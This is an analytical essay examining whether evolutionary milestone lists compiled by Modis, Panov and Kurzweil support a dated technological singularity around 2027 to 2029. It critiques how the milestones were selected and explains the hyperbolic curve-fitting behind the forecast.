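# Do evolutionary frameworks predict a near-term technological singularity?

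## The forecast and the theories of evolution behind it

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for earlier trends to describe. Most people who expect one base their argument on computers and artificial intelligence, but a smaller group bases it on evolution. This group lists the major steps in the history of the cosmos, the Earth, life and technology, and finds that the gaps between them keep shrinking. In one widely used list, a billion years separate the first cells with nuclei from the first multicellular life, about 6,000 years separate farming from the wheel and writing, and 125 years separate the industrial revolution from radio, electricity and the aeroplane. If the gaps shrink by a regular rule, one can calculate when they would reach zero, and the two best-known calculations give 2027 and 2029.

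Nazaretyan (2017) argues in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* that the curve of evolution turns vertical around the middle of this century, when the speed of evolution tends to infinity and the time between major transitions tends to zero. From this one curve, he concludes that evolution on Earth cannot go on as it has for four billion years, and that a change comparable to the origin of life has to come before 2100.

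### Big History and the authors

Most of this work belongs to Big History, which the International Big History Association, quoted by Korotayev and LePoire in *The Singularity in Big History*, defines as the study of "the integrated history of the Cosmos, Earth, Life, and Humanity". Big historians divide this history at thresholds. Agriculture is the seventh and the modern revolution the eighth, so with a sound calculation of the singularity's date, they would know when to expect the ninth.

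Treating all this as one process requires a theory, and Grinin and Grinin (2020) supply an explicit one in *Megaevolution*. They divide everything since the Big Bang into ten phases and argue that the same rules carry over from each phase to the next. One rule is "block assemblage", by which particles make up atoms, cells make up organisms, and societies borrow whole religions and legal systems from each other. They argue that evolution speeds up because 90 to 99 per cent of anything new consists of parts that already exist. They may be right, but the rule gives only a direction, and nobody could derive a year from it. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) also runs from the Big Bang to machine intelligence. It uses the single mathematical language of dynamical systems (the mathematics of how a state changes over time), and it expressly disclaims predictive power across all scales. One can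 accept the unified account and still have no reason to expect anything in particular in 2029.

Panov, LePoire and colleagues, in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, distinguish two "arms" of evolution. In the first, which starts at the Big Bang, matter condensed into galaxies, stars and planets at a slowing pace. The forecast depends only on the second, in which life, humans and civilisations followed at a quickening pace. Nazaretyan places the switch from slowing to quickening at about 10 billion years ago.

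Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the argument famous with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He divides evolution into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and a last in which the universe "wakes up". Four of them have begun, and the singularity, which he dates to 2045, belongs to the fifth. He calls the pattern behind them the law of accelerating returns. As *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) explains, Kurzweil accepts that progress in any single technology eventually levels off. He expects a faster-improving technology to take over each time, so that overall progress keeps rising.

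Kurzweil took one of his main sets of dates from Theodore Modis, a forecaster at Growth Dynamics in Lugano, who draws the opposite conclusion from them. Modis defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumes that all the milestones on his list are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next. On this measure, he concluded in 2002 that complexity was near its peak and would soon decline. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the latest milestone and does not expect another of comparable importance until around 2050 to 2052.

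The physicist Alexander Panov, working in Moscow, compiled a list without knowing of Modis's and presented his results in 2003. He plotted the number of revolutions per year, whereas Kurzweil plotted the time until the next one. Panov's measure, the macrodevelopment rate, is one divided by the gap in years, and it makes the acceleration much easier to analyse. The Australian economist Graeme Snooks had written about accelerating change in *The Dynamic Society* (1996). Nazaretyan treats the three men's work as a single discovery, which he says Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil made independently and with a "unanimous" result.

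Andrey Korotayev of HSE University in Moscow then fitted simple formulas to the lists of Modis and Panov in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), and published an updated version in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). He believes the acceleration is real but disputes Nazaretyan's claim that three independent calculations put the singularity near the middle of the century. Snooks never tried to calculate a date for the singularity, Kurzweil did not formally extrapolate from the milestones, and Panov's calculation gave 2004, decades earlier than Nazaretyan's date.

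### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula gives an infinite value. The standard example is $k/x$, which grows without bound as $x$ approaches zero. Kurzweil describes this case correctly in his book, and Korotayev is puzzled that Kurzweil did not recognise the same shape in his own graph of milestones, which appears a few pages earlier.

The word "singularity" also has a historical meaning, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people know them. In this sense, a singularity is a break in history, which involves no formula and doesn't require anything to become infinite.

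A third idea comes from I. J. Good, another mathematician, who described an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This is a claim about a feedback loop in AI research, and it does not rely on fossil evidence.

People move easily between these meanings. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the world was now in the singularity, while describing the transition as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. He could mean a break in history or a feedback loop, but not a mathematical singularity, because an exponential curve doesn't have one.

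No real process runs infinitely fast, so Panov and colleagues call the singular point unattainable and infer that evolution must change its mode before reaching it. A formula that becomes infinite in 2029 does have to stop describing the facts by then, but it could stop much earlier, and the change could be quite gentle. For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors published a formula for world population that becomes infinite in November 2026. It worked well until the early 1970s. Then the birth rate fell, population growth slowed, and the formula became increasingly inaccurate.

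History can also change sharply without any quantity becoming infinite, as it did, by most people's standards, during the industrial revolution. An intelligence explosion could likewise begin even if the milestone curve has no predictive value, because such an explosion depends on whether AI systems can improve AI systems and how quickly each further improvement gets harder. It could also level off at some physical limit. Refuting the milestone curve therefore does not show that AI progress will slow down.

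Dates given for the singularity can refer to different things. Kurzweil bases his date of 2045 on the price of computing. He calculates that by then $1,000 will buy a billion times the power of all human brains combined. This extrapolates from computer hardware and doesn't use the history of life. Korotayev's date, 2029, is the year when the denominator in his fitted formula reaches zero. He notes that Kurzweil has more recently given the same year, but a footnote adds that Kurzweil's date is a medical forecast of when humans will become immortal.

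*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) defends the evolutionary view. It presents the technological singularity as the continuation of an exponential and accelerating rise in complexity since evolution began, and acknowledges that critics object to the word's link with infinity. Dropping the infinity answers the critics but also removes the basis for predicting a date, for reasons that depend on the shape of the curve.

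### Three curves, one of which has a singular year

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The quantity grows in proportion to its own size, $dy/dt = ry$, as money does at a fixed rate of interest. Hyperbolic growth follows

$$y = \frac{C}{t^* - t}$$

where $t^*$ is the singular year and $C$ is a constant. Its rate of increase goes with the square of its size, $dy/dt = y^2/C$, so when the quantity doubles, it grows four times as fast. Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out almost exponentially but slows as it nears a ceiling $K$: $dy/dt = ry(1 - y/K)$. It grows fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling.

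Suppose a quantity is 1 in year 0 and 2 in year 50. All three curves can pass through those two points. In the table, the hyperbola is 100 divided by the number of years left until year 100, the exponential doubles every 50 years, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 16.

| Year | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
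| 75 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 99 | 100 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 100 | no finite value | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 200 | – | 16 | 9.3 |
| 300 | – | 64 | 13.9 |

The hyperbolic quantity doubles whenever the number of years left before year 100 halves. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, then 12.5, and so on, so an unlimited number of doublings fits in before year 100. The exponential quantity doubles every 50 years and can do so forever, so it has no such special year. Kurzweil writes of the "knee" of an exponential curve, where it seems to shoot upwards, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

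The logistic curve has a date of a sort, its inflection point, at about year 178 in this example. But nobody could find it from the first fifty years, because a logistic curve with a ceiling of 160 passes through the same two points and reaches its inflection point much later.

At year 25 the three values lie within about 7 per cent of each other. With ordinary measurement errors, an observer in year 50 could not tell which curve they were on, although by year 100 the curves reach infinity, 4 and 3.8. The real record covers billions of years, long enough to distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential, and Korotayev's fits favour the hyperbola by a wide margin. But it is hard to tell from this record whether the hyperbola is continuing or has just begun to bend, because a bending curve differs from it only at the very end, where there are few milestones.

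The disagreement over the word "exponential" is partly about whether growth is plotted against calendar years or against steps. Korotayev faults Kurzweil for calling the acceleration exponential, and he is right for a graph against calendar years. But if each doubling counts as one step, the hyperbolic quantity in the example grows exponentially, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, with each step taking less time than the last. A process like this is exponential in the number of milestones and hyperbolic in time.

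Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, plots 27 values of complexity this way, against the number of the milestone, and fits both an exponential and a logistic curve to them. The two curves describe the past about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the most recent value. The exponential puts the next five milestones at 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, crowding towards a limit at about 2022, as they would before a singular year. The logistic curve puts the next milestone in 2033 and the fifth in 2515. The most recent value is the main evidence in the data for choosing between these forecasts.

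### What a dated forecast would need

The macrodevelopment rate is one divided by the gap between milestones, so it depends on which milestones the author picks. Adding one event in the middle of a 100-year gap doubles the rate there. An author who recalls more events from recent centuries than from the Jurassic will find acceleration whether or not any took place. Defining a milestone in advance, and applying the definition in the same way to bacteria and to computers, would guard against this. Modis acknowledges that such lists may suffer from the compiler's "personal biases", and he emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates to widen the choice. Asking more people helps with one person's biases but does less about a bias that everyone shares, such as a better memory for recent events. The best argument for the lists is that two of them, from entirely different sources, produced nearly the same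 formula. This persuaded Korotayev, who had also had serious doubts about the selection and dating of the milestones.

Even with decent data, the curve still has to be distinguished from alternatives, especially those that look the same until shortly before the present. A close fit over four billion years is therefore weak evidence for it. It would be better evidence if someone fixed the curve in advance and the next few milestones then occurred when it predicted.

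The forecast also needs a mechanism. Korotayev himself attributes much of the close match between the singular years of the milestone lists and of world population to coincidence, and some coincidence is to be expected whenever people fit simple formulas to a few dozen points. An account of the mechanism would have to explain why the rate of change should grow in proportion to its own square in both the unplanned evolution of microbes and the planned work of industrial laboratories. It would also have to explain what could stop the process. Without such an account, we can't tell whether the conditions behind the old trend still hold.

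A forecaster also has to say in advance what event the date marks. Korotayev and LePoire report that contributors to their 2020 book on the subject variously read the trend as leading to a technological singularity, as a bounded logistic pattern, or as no pattern at all. Nazaretyan himself allows for several outcomes. After the singularity, the Earth may lose its civilisation and finally all life, complexity may settle at a plateau for a while, or it may rise to a new level at which intelligence spreads into the cosmos. It is hard to think of anything that could happen this century that would not fit one of these outcomes, since even a century without major change would count as a plateau. Korotayev's claim is easier to test. He reads the singular year as an inflection point and says that the slowdown started some decades before it, which one can check against figures for population, output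 and invention.

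## How the lists of evolutionary milestones were made

### Modis's list

The forecasts of 2027 and 2029 each start from one man's list of dates. Modis (2002) writes in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that his list began with 20 milestones he and some colleagues wrote down in a brainstorming session. Their dates followed a smooth curve, but critics objected that the choice of events might be biased. He then looked for other people's lists, partly by searching the internet for phrases like "Major Events in the History of...".

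Modis kept twelve lists. They include the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year, a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, a list from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and lists from several works on human origins. One list in the data came from a Nobel laureate, the biochemist Paul Boyer, who sent 25 events. Modis left out Boyer's last two, which were forecasts that humans would devastate the environment and then disappear. He also had to supply the exact dates for Sagan's, the museum's and Boyer's lists.

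He compiled the thirteenth list himself. He thought his extensive reading qualified him to do so, and he needed events from the twentieth century, which the other compilers had mostly neglected. The two most recent milestones therefore rest on his judgment alone. The first, around 1950, groups the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy. The second, dated 1995, groups the internet and the human genome. A calculation of the singular year is more sensitive to these two dates than to any others.

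Modis had 302 dates in all, many of them for the same event. To merge them, he drew a histogram, which shows how many dates fall into each interval of time. He made the intervals longer further back in time and chose them so that each held one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster became the date of one "canonical" milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil dropped the Big Bang and plotted the other 27. Modis took the year 2000 as the present, though Korotayev suspects that he worked out a few of the dates some years earlier and never adjusted them.

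The averaging produces some strange entries. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears at 54.6 million years ago, although the museum, *Britannica* and Modis's own thirteenth list all put it at 65 or 66 million. The Cambrian explosion, when most of the major groups of animals appeared, is at 430 million years, about 100 million years later than in the lists that were averaged. In a paper written twenty years after the first, Modis explains that each date stands for a cluster of events, so single events can look "somewhat off". The same paper places the "first use of tools" 210 million years ago, together with the first mammals, birds and dinosaurs, which averaging does not easily explain.

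A 2003 magazine version of the list dates agriculture to 19,200 years ago and "techniques for starting fire" to 11,000. Korotayev calls this a misprint and swaps the two dates. But Modis gives the same dates as the magazine in the later paper, and the one for agriculture may well come from Sagan's calendar, which has 19,000 years ago. The curve depends only on the dates, so swapping these two labels, or shuffling all 27, gives the same singular year.

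The widening intervals matter more. If each interval is about twice as long as the next and supplies exactly one milestone, the gaps between milestones will roughly halve each time, whatever the events are. On this list, the age of the milestones falls by an average factor of a little over two per step. Modis says the choice of intervals was not arbitrary and "became obvious" once he had plotted the dates on several scales. The method also can't create acceleration on its own, since events spread evenly through time would leave almost all the recent intervals empty. His own list of 25 events shows the crowding without any averaging. But once every interval contains at least one event, the method makes the pattern look much more regular than it does in the raw dates.

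### Panov's list

In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) writes that there is "no exact method" for choosing what he calls biospheric revolutions, and he offers his list as a hypothesis for discussion. Nazaretyan had proposed certain signs of a revolution, and Panov looked for events that showed them. He relied on the literature on fossils and bacteria for the time before humans, and on the Russian historian Igor Diakonov and the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza, who had each divided human history into periods, for the time after.

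The Russian version of Panov's list has 20 events, from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. The English version ends with the information revolution in 1950. Korotayev used the Russian version, and needed the 1991 event only to measure the gap after 1950. Panov thinks any of his dates could move by up to 30 per cent of its age without harm, which is reasonable when the ages range from billions of years to about a decade.

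Panov's reliance on Diakonov and Kapitza is more of a problem. Panov reports that Diakonov had already described human history as accelerating towards a "singularity of history" in the near future, and that Kapitza had proposed that each period is 2.5 to 3 times shorter than the one before. Panov gets a factor of 2.67 for his full list and presents this as confirming the earlier calculations. But he cites Diakonov for all of the last seven events on the English list, from farming to the information revolution. Anyone who takes dates from scholars who arranged history as an accelerating series should expect those dates to show the same acceleration.

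### How far the two lists agree

The table shows about half of the entries. Dates are in years before 2000 unless marked CE.

| Modis-Kurzweil list | Panov list |
|---|---|
| Milky Way, first stars: 10 billion | no counterpart |
| Origin of life: 4 billion | Origin of life: 4 billion |
| First cells with nuclei, oxygen in the air: 2 billion | Oxygen crisis: 1.5 billion |
| First multicellular life: 1 billion | no counterpart |
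| Cambrian explosion: 430 million | Cambrian explosion: 590–510 million |
| First flowering plants: 139 million | no counterpart |
| First primates, asteroid collision: 54.6 million | Dinosaurs die out, mammals take over: 66 million |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge: 5.1 million | Human line separates from other apes: 4.4 million |
| First stone tools: 2.2 million | First stone tools: 2–1.6 million |
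| Domestication of fire: 325,000 | Fire: 700,000–600,000 |
| Agriculture: 11,000 | Agriculture: 12,000–9,000 |
| Fall of Rome, zero and decimals: 1,440 | Beginning of the Middle Ages: 400–630 CE |
| Modern physics, radio, aeroplane: 100 | no counterpart |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy: 50 | Information revolution: 1950 CE |
| Internet, human genome: 5 | Collapse of the communist bloc: 1991 CE |

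Korotayev argues that the lists are independent. Panov first read Modis's article in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Their bibliographies share no items. Modis used only works in English, whereas 18 of Panov's 30 references are Russian works, 9 are Russian translations and only 3 are in English. (The later English version of Panov's paper does cite *Britannica*, as Modis had, so Korotayev excluded that version for the "purity of experiment".) He also finds that the contents differ considerably. Only the origin of life has the same name and date on both lists, and he calls the correlation between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans "really weak". He argues that if two lists this different lead to nearly the same formula, the formula must describe something real.

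The lists agree better than he acknowledges. His comparison covers the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, in which Panov has seven events. Modis's list has a date within 30 per cent of each, the same margin that Panov allows for his own dates. This alone proves little, because Modis has ten dates in that period and most dates would fall near one of them. The events are better evidence, because both lists include the extinction of the dinosaurs, the separation of the human line from the other apes, and the making of stone tools, in that order. Both also include fire, although their dates for it differ by about a factor of two.

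Overlap between the lists is unsurprising. Modis and Panov read different books, but the books describe the same fossils, and Russian and American palaeontologists use the same geological time scale. Five of Panov's revolutions are the starts of the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic, Cenozoic, Neogene and Quaternary, which are all divisions of that scale. Sagan went through much of the same scale period by period when he filled in his calendar.

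Both men were also looking for the steps that led from microbes to people with computers, an outcome they already knew. Each list stops within about ten years of the time its compiler was working. The separate bibliographies show that neither man copied the other, but they could still have made the same choices for the same reasons. Their agreement would be much more impressive if one of the lists dated from 1800, or if one of the men had been trying to explain something other than humans.

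### Following one line of descent

On the Modis-Kurzweil list, 19 of the 27 entries concern apes and humans, as do 15 of the 20 on Panov's. Those entries cover less than 1 per cent of the time since life began. This emphasis comes partly from the sources. Three of the twelve outside lists that Modis collected deal only with primates and human ancestors, while no list in the collection deals only with beetles or grasses. One of the three has 23 entries, including the fossil ape *Krishnapithecus* and an upper jaw from Samburu in Kenya, and another is just a sequence of 14 human-like species.

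Panov picks the leaders of evolution with hindsight. He names the reptiles, the mammals and finally *Homo sapiens* as successive leaders, and if the claim concerns only the leader, then the other lineages don't matter. But a hundred million years ago, nothing marked out the small mammals of the time as future leaders. A historian of insects would list the first insects, wings and colonies, and might then find little to add for the last fifty million years. Modis concedes that his universe is "anthropic" and ignores what happened elsewhere, but he argues that "the human point of view is all that counts". That view may be enough for a history of ourselves, but it is a weak basis for a law of evolution.

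Boyer's list shows how much the choice of milestones depends on the compiler. As a biochemist, he knew a great deal about early life, and 11 of his events fall between 4 billion and 2.1 billion years ago, among them photosynthesis and the ability to use oxygen for energy. Only two more events come between then and the first humans, 2.6 million years ago, so his milestones become rarer for most of the history of life. Panov writes of the same early period that the biosphere existed for its first 2 to 2.5 billion years "without any great shocks".

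Sagan's entries depend on his format. In a calendar that fits about 15 billion years into one year, a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. Sagan lists an event about every 40 million years from the Cambrian to the first flowers, and about every 500 years from the first Egyptian dynasties to the Renaissance. Events don't accelerate within either period, and the acceleration between them appears only because he switches from counting days to counting seconds. Modis noticed this and treated it as a defect of Sagan's data, but his own widening intervals also impose a spacing on events, though one that changes more smoothly.

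Modis also found that important events in his data came at a fairly constant rate from roughly 800 million to 20 million years ago, which fits poorly with a single smooth acceleration. This period, nearly a fifth of the history of life, saw the first fish, forests, dinosaurs, birds and flowers, and has the fullest fossil record of large organisms.

I doubt that any reasonable selection of events would make the acceleration disappear. Life was mostly microbial for most of its history, and people invented writing, steam engines and computers in roughly the last one per cent of the time since the first modern humans. But even compilers who try hard to be fair will find more events from recent times, because written records, surviving tools and datable ruins all become more plentiful towards the present.

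### Counting the Milky Way and the internet as equals

Comparing the gaps between milestones requires assuming that each milestone is about as important as the next. Modis justifies this by Pareto's rule that a fifth of the events account for four fifths of the effect. He argues that if one keeps only the most important events, they will be of comparable importance. This doesn't follow, since even the ten largest earthquakes of the last century differ more than tenfold in the energy they released. Modis accepts that his error estimates leave out the uncertainty from this assumption.

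Modis has a better answer to the specific complaint about putting galaxies and the internet on one list. He reports that the fitted curves hardly move if he drops the first two milestones and starts with the Earth, and that they would not change much even if he dropped everything before humans. Including the Milky Way therefore does little to distort the curve or to support it. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, treats cosmic evolution after the Big Bang as a separate process that slowed down, which leaves even less reason to include the galaxy in a list about acceleration.

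The bundling of events is harder to excuse. Modis counts the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik as one milestone. Counting the transistor (1947), DNA (1953) and Sputnik (1957) separately would give gaps of four to six years in the middle of the century, and a far higher rate of change. A list with fewer events gives a lower rate. Modis reproduces a list by Richard Coren, who wrote *The Evolutionary Trajectory*, with 13 events since the Big Bang. Coren goes directly from printing to digital computers, 500 years later, and leaves out the industrial revolution. Modis's list has three gaps in the same 500 years, so its average rate of change is about three times as high. There is no rule for how big an event has to be, so neither author has made a mistake.

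### Kurzweil's fifteen lists

Kurzweil answered the charge of bias by using more lists. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plots the events from 15 lists on one graph, with each event's age on one axis and the time to the next event on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies by ten. The points lie in a band around a straight line. If one compiler had invented the acceleration, the events chosen by the others should not show it.

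But the 15 lists are much less varied than they sound, because the graph largely reuses data that Modis compiled. Twelve are outside lists that he collected, two of them from the same symposium volume. One is a list of 25 events that he added himself, and another is his canonical list, which averages those thirteen. The last is Coren's, from an appendix to the same article.

The straight line is also easier to get than it looks. An event 500 million years ago can't have a gap of more than 500 million years after it, and on a short list the gap will often be nearly that long. One of the 15 lists, from a book by the astronomer Jean Heidmann, goes from the Cambrian explosion straight to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, 3.5 million years ago. That gap is more than 99 per cent of the Cambrian explosion's age, so the point falls almost on the line where gap and age are equal. Two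 of the lists end with an entry for the present, which one of them calls "Us". In Kurzweil's data, the gap after the arrival of modern humans on the *Britannica* list is 99,999 years, because the next event is the present.

Pooling the lists helps with errors that differ between compilers, such as Sagan's early date for agriculture or Boyer's emphasis on microbes. But all the compilers lived in the late twentieth century and had better records of recent times, and most were explaining how we got here. Adding a sixteenth list of the same kind would not correct the biases that result.

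### A rule of memory

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests what the shared bias might be. He first makes a list that Kurzweil could have used. Counting a human lifetime as 80 years, he goes back 512 lifetimes from 2040, then 256, then 128, and so on. With an error of about 10 per cent, he finds something important at every step: modern humans leave Africa, hunters invent the bow, farming begins, and eventually the personal computer arrives. He includes a mathematical theory of universal AI, from his own field, among the recent events and asks whether anyone will count it as a milestone in the future.

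Schmidhuber then advises readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963, would very much like to see the end point, and can't expect to live long past 2040, which gives him a motive to find patterns that fit. He adds that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries and may have a similar bias. He imagines a historian in 1525 who looks back on printing in Europe (around 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first, so this historian would expect history to converge around 1540.

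Perhaps, Schmidhuber suggests, people and societies give equal amounts of memory to longer and longer stretches of the past. The period between two and four lifetimes ago would get about as much space in the history books as the period between four and eight. This has an exact consequence. Suppose a compiler remembers $k$ events from every such doubling of age. At an age of $x$ years, the number of remembered events per year is then

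$$\frac{k}{x \ln 2}$$

because adding this up from $x$ to $2x$ gives $k$. It is the same $k/x$ curve that describes the milestones, apart from a constant, and it becomes infinite at $x = 0$, the compiler's own present. The ages on the Modis-Kurzweil list span about 31 doublings, so a compiler who remembered slightly less than one event per doubling would produce a list very much like it, even if the true rate of important events had never changed.

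Schmidhuber offers this as a question and doesn't test it. Forgetting also can't explain all of the acceleration, since industry, for example, really did appear only recently. For the time before humans, the rule would have to apply to textbooks and rocks, which is plausible because older rocks have had longer to erode and their fossils are scarcer. Even though some of the acceleration is real, the dated forecast depends on the particular shape $k/x$, which forgetting can produce without any law of evolution.

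Comparing lists compiled in different centuries can distinguish the two explanations. If the lists reflect a real law, they should all give the same year for the singularity, but if they reflect memory, later compilers should get later years. Panov's date of 2004, plus or minus 15 years, is within a year or so of when he was writing, as expected if the lists reflect memory. Korotayev's dates are about 25 years later, and a difference that small depends on the last few entries. The only much older case Korotayev mentions is a similar calculation that the American historian Henry Adams tried in 1909. One version gave 1921, only 12 years ahead, and the other gave 2025.

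## How a list of dates yields a predicted year

Anyone with a spreadsheet can repeat the calculation that leads from these lists to 2027 or 2029. The forecaster converts the gap after each milestone into a macrodevelopment rate, guesses a singular year $t^*$, and plots each rate against the number of years from its milestone to $t^*$. The forecaster then tries other values of $t^*$ and keeps the one whose points lie closest to a simple curve.

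### A worked example

Modis dates the Renaissance to 539 years before 2000, or 1461, and the industrial revolution to 225 years before 2000, or 1775. The gap is 314 years, so the rate is 1/314, or about 0.0032 milestones per year. Korotayev assigns each rate to the start of its gap, here 1461. If the singular year is 2029, 1461 is 568 years before it, and his curve gives a rate of 2.054/568, or about 0.0036 milestones per year. At that rate, the next milestone would come 277 years after the Renaissance, nearly 40 years before Modis's date for the industrial revolution.

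The last milestone on a list has no successor, so the 27 entries of the Modis-Kurzweil list give 26 rates. The table compares eight of the gaps between milestones with the corresponding gaps from the curve.

| Milestone that starts the gap | Years left before 2029 | Actual gap (years) | Gap from the curve (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.95 billion |
| First mammals and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
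| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1,645,000 | 1,071,000 |
| Agriculture | 11,029 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Renaissance | 568 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial revolution | 254 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, radio, aeroplane | 129 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 79 | 45 | 38 |

Because the constant in the formula is about 2, the next milestone on the curve arrives when about half the remaining time has passed. With 200 years left, milestones come about once a century, and with 2 billion years left, about once every billion years.

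The same rule guides the choice of $t^*$. If the singular year were 2000, there would have been 50 years left in 1950, and the next milestone should have come after 25 years, but on Modis's list it came after 45. If the singular year were 2100, there would have been 200 years left in 1900, and the next gap should have been 100 years, but it was 50. A year somewhere in between fits both gaps better. Korotayev finds the best-fitting year by least squares, the standard method of minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the fitted and observed rates, here measured on a logarithmic scale.

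For the Modis-Kurzweil list he gets

$$y = \frac{2.054}{x^{1.003}}$$

where $y$ is the macrodevelopment rate and $x$ is the number of years left before 2029. For Panov's list he gets $1.886/x^{1.01}$, with 2027 as the singular year. Both exponents are so close to 1 that he drops them, which leaves two hyperbolas, $2.054/(2029 - t)$ and $1.886/(2027 - t)$. He reports an $R^2$ of 0.9989 for the first list and 0.9991 for the second. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the points that a curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

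### Panov's geometric series

Panov had already calculated a date from his own list by a different route. He numbered the revolutions from zero and assumed that the time left before the singular year shrinks by the same factor at each one:

$$t_n = t^* - \frac{T}{\alpha^n}$$

Here $t_n$ is the date of revolution number $n$, $T$ is the total time covered (about four billion years) and $\alpha$ is the factor. If the formula holds, the logarithm of the time left falls by the same amount at every revolution, so the points form a straight line. Panov found that the line fit best with $\alpha = 2.67 \pm 0.15$ and $t^* = 2004 \pm 15$. He thought it "funny to note" that 2.67 is close to $e$, the base of natural logarithms.

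Panov's series and Korotayev's hyperbola look like two separate discoveries, but one follows from the other. Let $x$ be the time left at one milestone, and suppose that at the next one it has shrunk to $x/r$. The gap between them is

$$x - \frac{x}{r} = x\,\frac{r-1}{r}$$

and one divided by this gap is the rate:

$$y = \frac{r}{r-1}\cdot\frac{1}{t^* - t}$$

Any series in which the time left shrinks by a constant ratio $r$ is also exactly a hyperbola in the rate, with $C = r/(r-1)$. For example, $r = 2$ gives $C = 2$, which means each interval takes up half the remaining time. Finding the hyperbola in a list of dates therefore adds no evidence beyond finding the series.

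The constant is also a poor measure of pace, because the formula turns large differences in the ratio into smaller differences in the constant. A ratio of 2 gives a constant of 2, a ratio of 3 gives 1.5, and a ratio of 10 gives 1.1. The time left shrinks by a factor of about 2.1 per milestone on the Modis-Kurzweil list and about 2.7 on Panov's, a considerable difference in pace. Yet Korotayev's two constants differ by only 9 per cent, and he counts their closeness among the signs that the lists describe the same law.

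Panov's ratio of 2.67 should give a constant of 1.60, but Korotayev's fit has 1.886. The real gaps are uneven, which pushes the fitted constant up a little, but most of the difference arises because Korotayev fitted the curve with an exponent of 1.01 and then changed the exponent to 1 without refitting the constant. At the origin of life, $x^{0.01}$ is about 1.25, so this change raises the curve there by a quarter. Fitting Panov's list with the exponent fixed at 1 gives a constant of about 1.67.

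The constant even depends on where in the gap one places the rate. Korotayev mentions in a note that dating each rate to the middle of its gap, instead of the start, brings the constant closer to 1. For a regular series with a ratio of 2.67, it falls from 1.60 to 1.10. This doesn't change the singular year of a regular series, but it makes the constant a poor candidate for a law of nature.

Panov called his formula a description, not a theory of evolution, and said it could not support serious prediction into the far future. He did extend it backwards, to the chemistry that came before life. If the series continues that far back, the chemical stage should have lasted between five and seven billion years. By the estimate Panov cites, it lasted less than 0.2 billion years on Earth, about a thirtieth of the predicted time.

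Panov concluded that the chemistry had begun on older planets elsewhere in the galaxy and had spread to Earth through space. He may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the series doesn't hold outside the dates he fitted it to. A forecast for the 21st century also falls outside those dates, at the later end.

### Why "exponential" is the wrong label

The milestone rates on Kurzweil's graphs follow a power law, $y = C/x^b$, although he calls the acceleration exponential. An exponential would form a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis and ordinary calendar time along the bottom. On such a graph, the milestone rates stay low for billions of years and then rise steeply at the right-hand edge. They form a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic, as a power law does. When $b$ equals 1, the power law is a hyperbola.

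Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, fits an exponential and a hyperbola to the Modis-Kurzweil list. The best exponential has an $R^2$ of 0.2755, against 0.999 for the hyperbola. The exponential also implies an absurd history, in which the rate of milestones doubles roughly every 700 million years and has now reached about 0.000007 per year, or one every 140,000 years. For two billion years ago, it gives a milestone about every million years, where the list has a gap of a billion years.

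The comparison shows that milestones on these lists crowd towards the present much faster than a constant doubling time allows. But many other curves would also fit the same data better than an exponential, so the comparison supports the hyperbola less than the two figures suggest.

### A slope that many lists would give

Suppose a 70-year-old woman lists the main events of her life, and they happened 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago. The gap after each event is half the number of years since it happened, so the rate is exactly $2/x$, where $x$ is that number of years. On two logarithmic axes, the points lie exactly on a line with a slope of −1, so $R^2$ is 1. The singular year is this year. If she makes the same sort of list ten years from now, the singular year will be ten years later.

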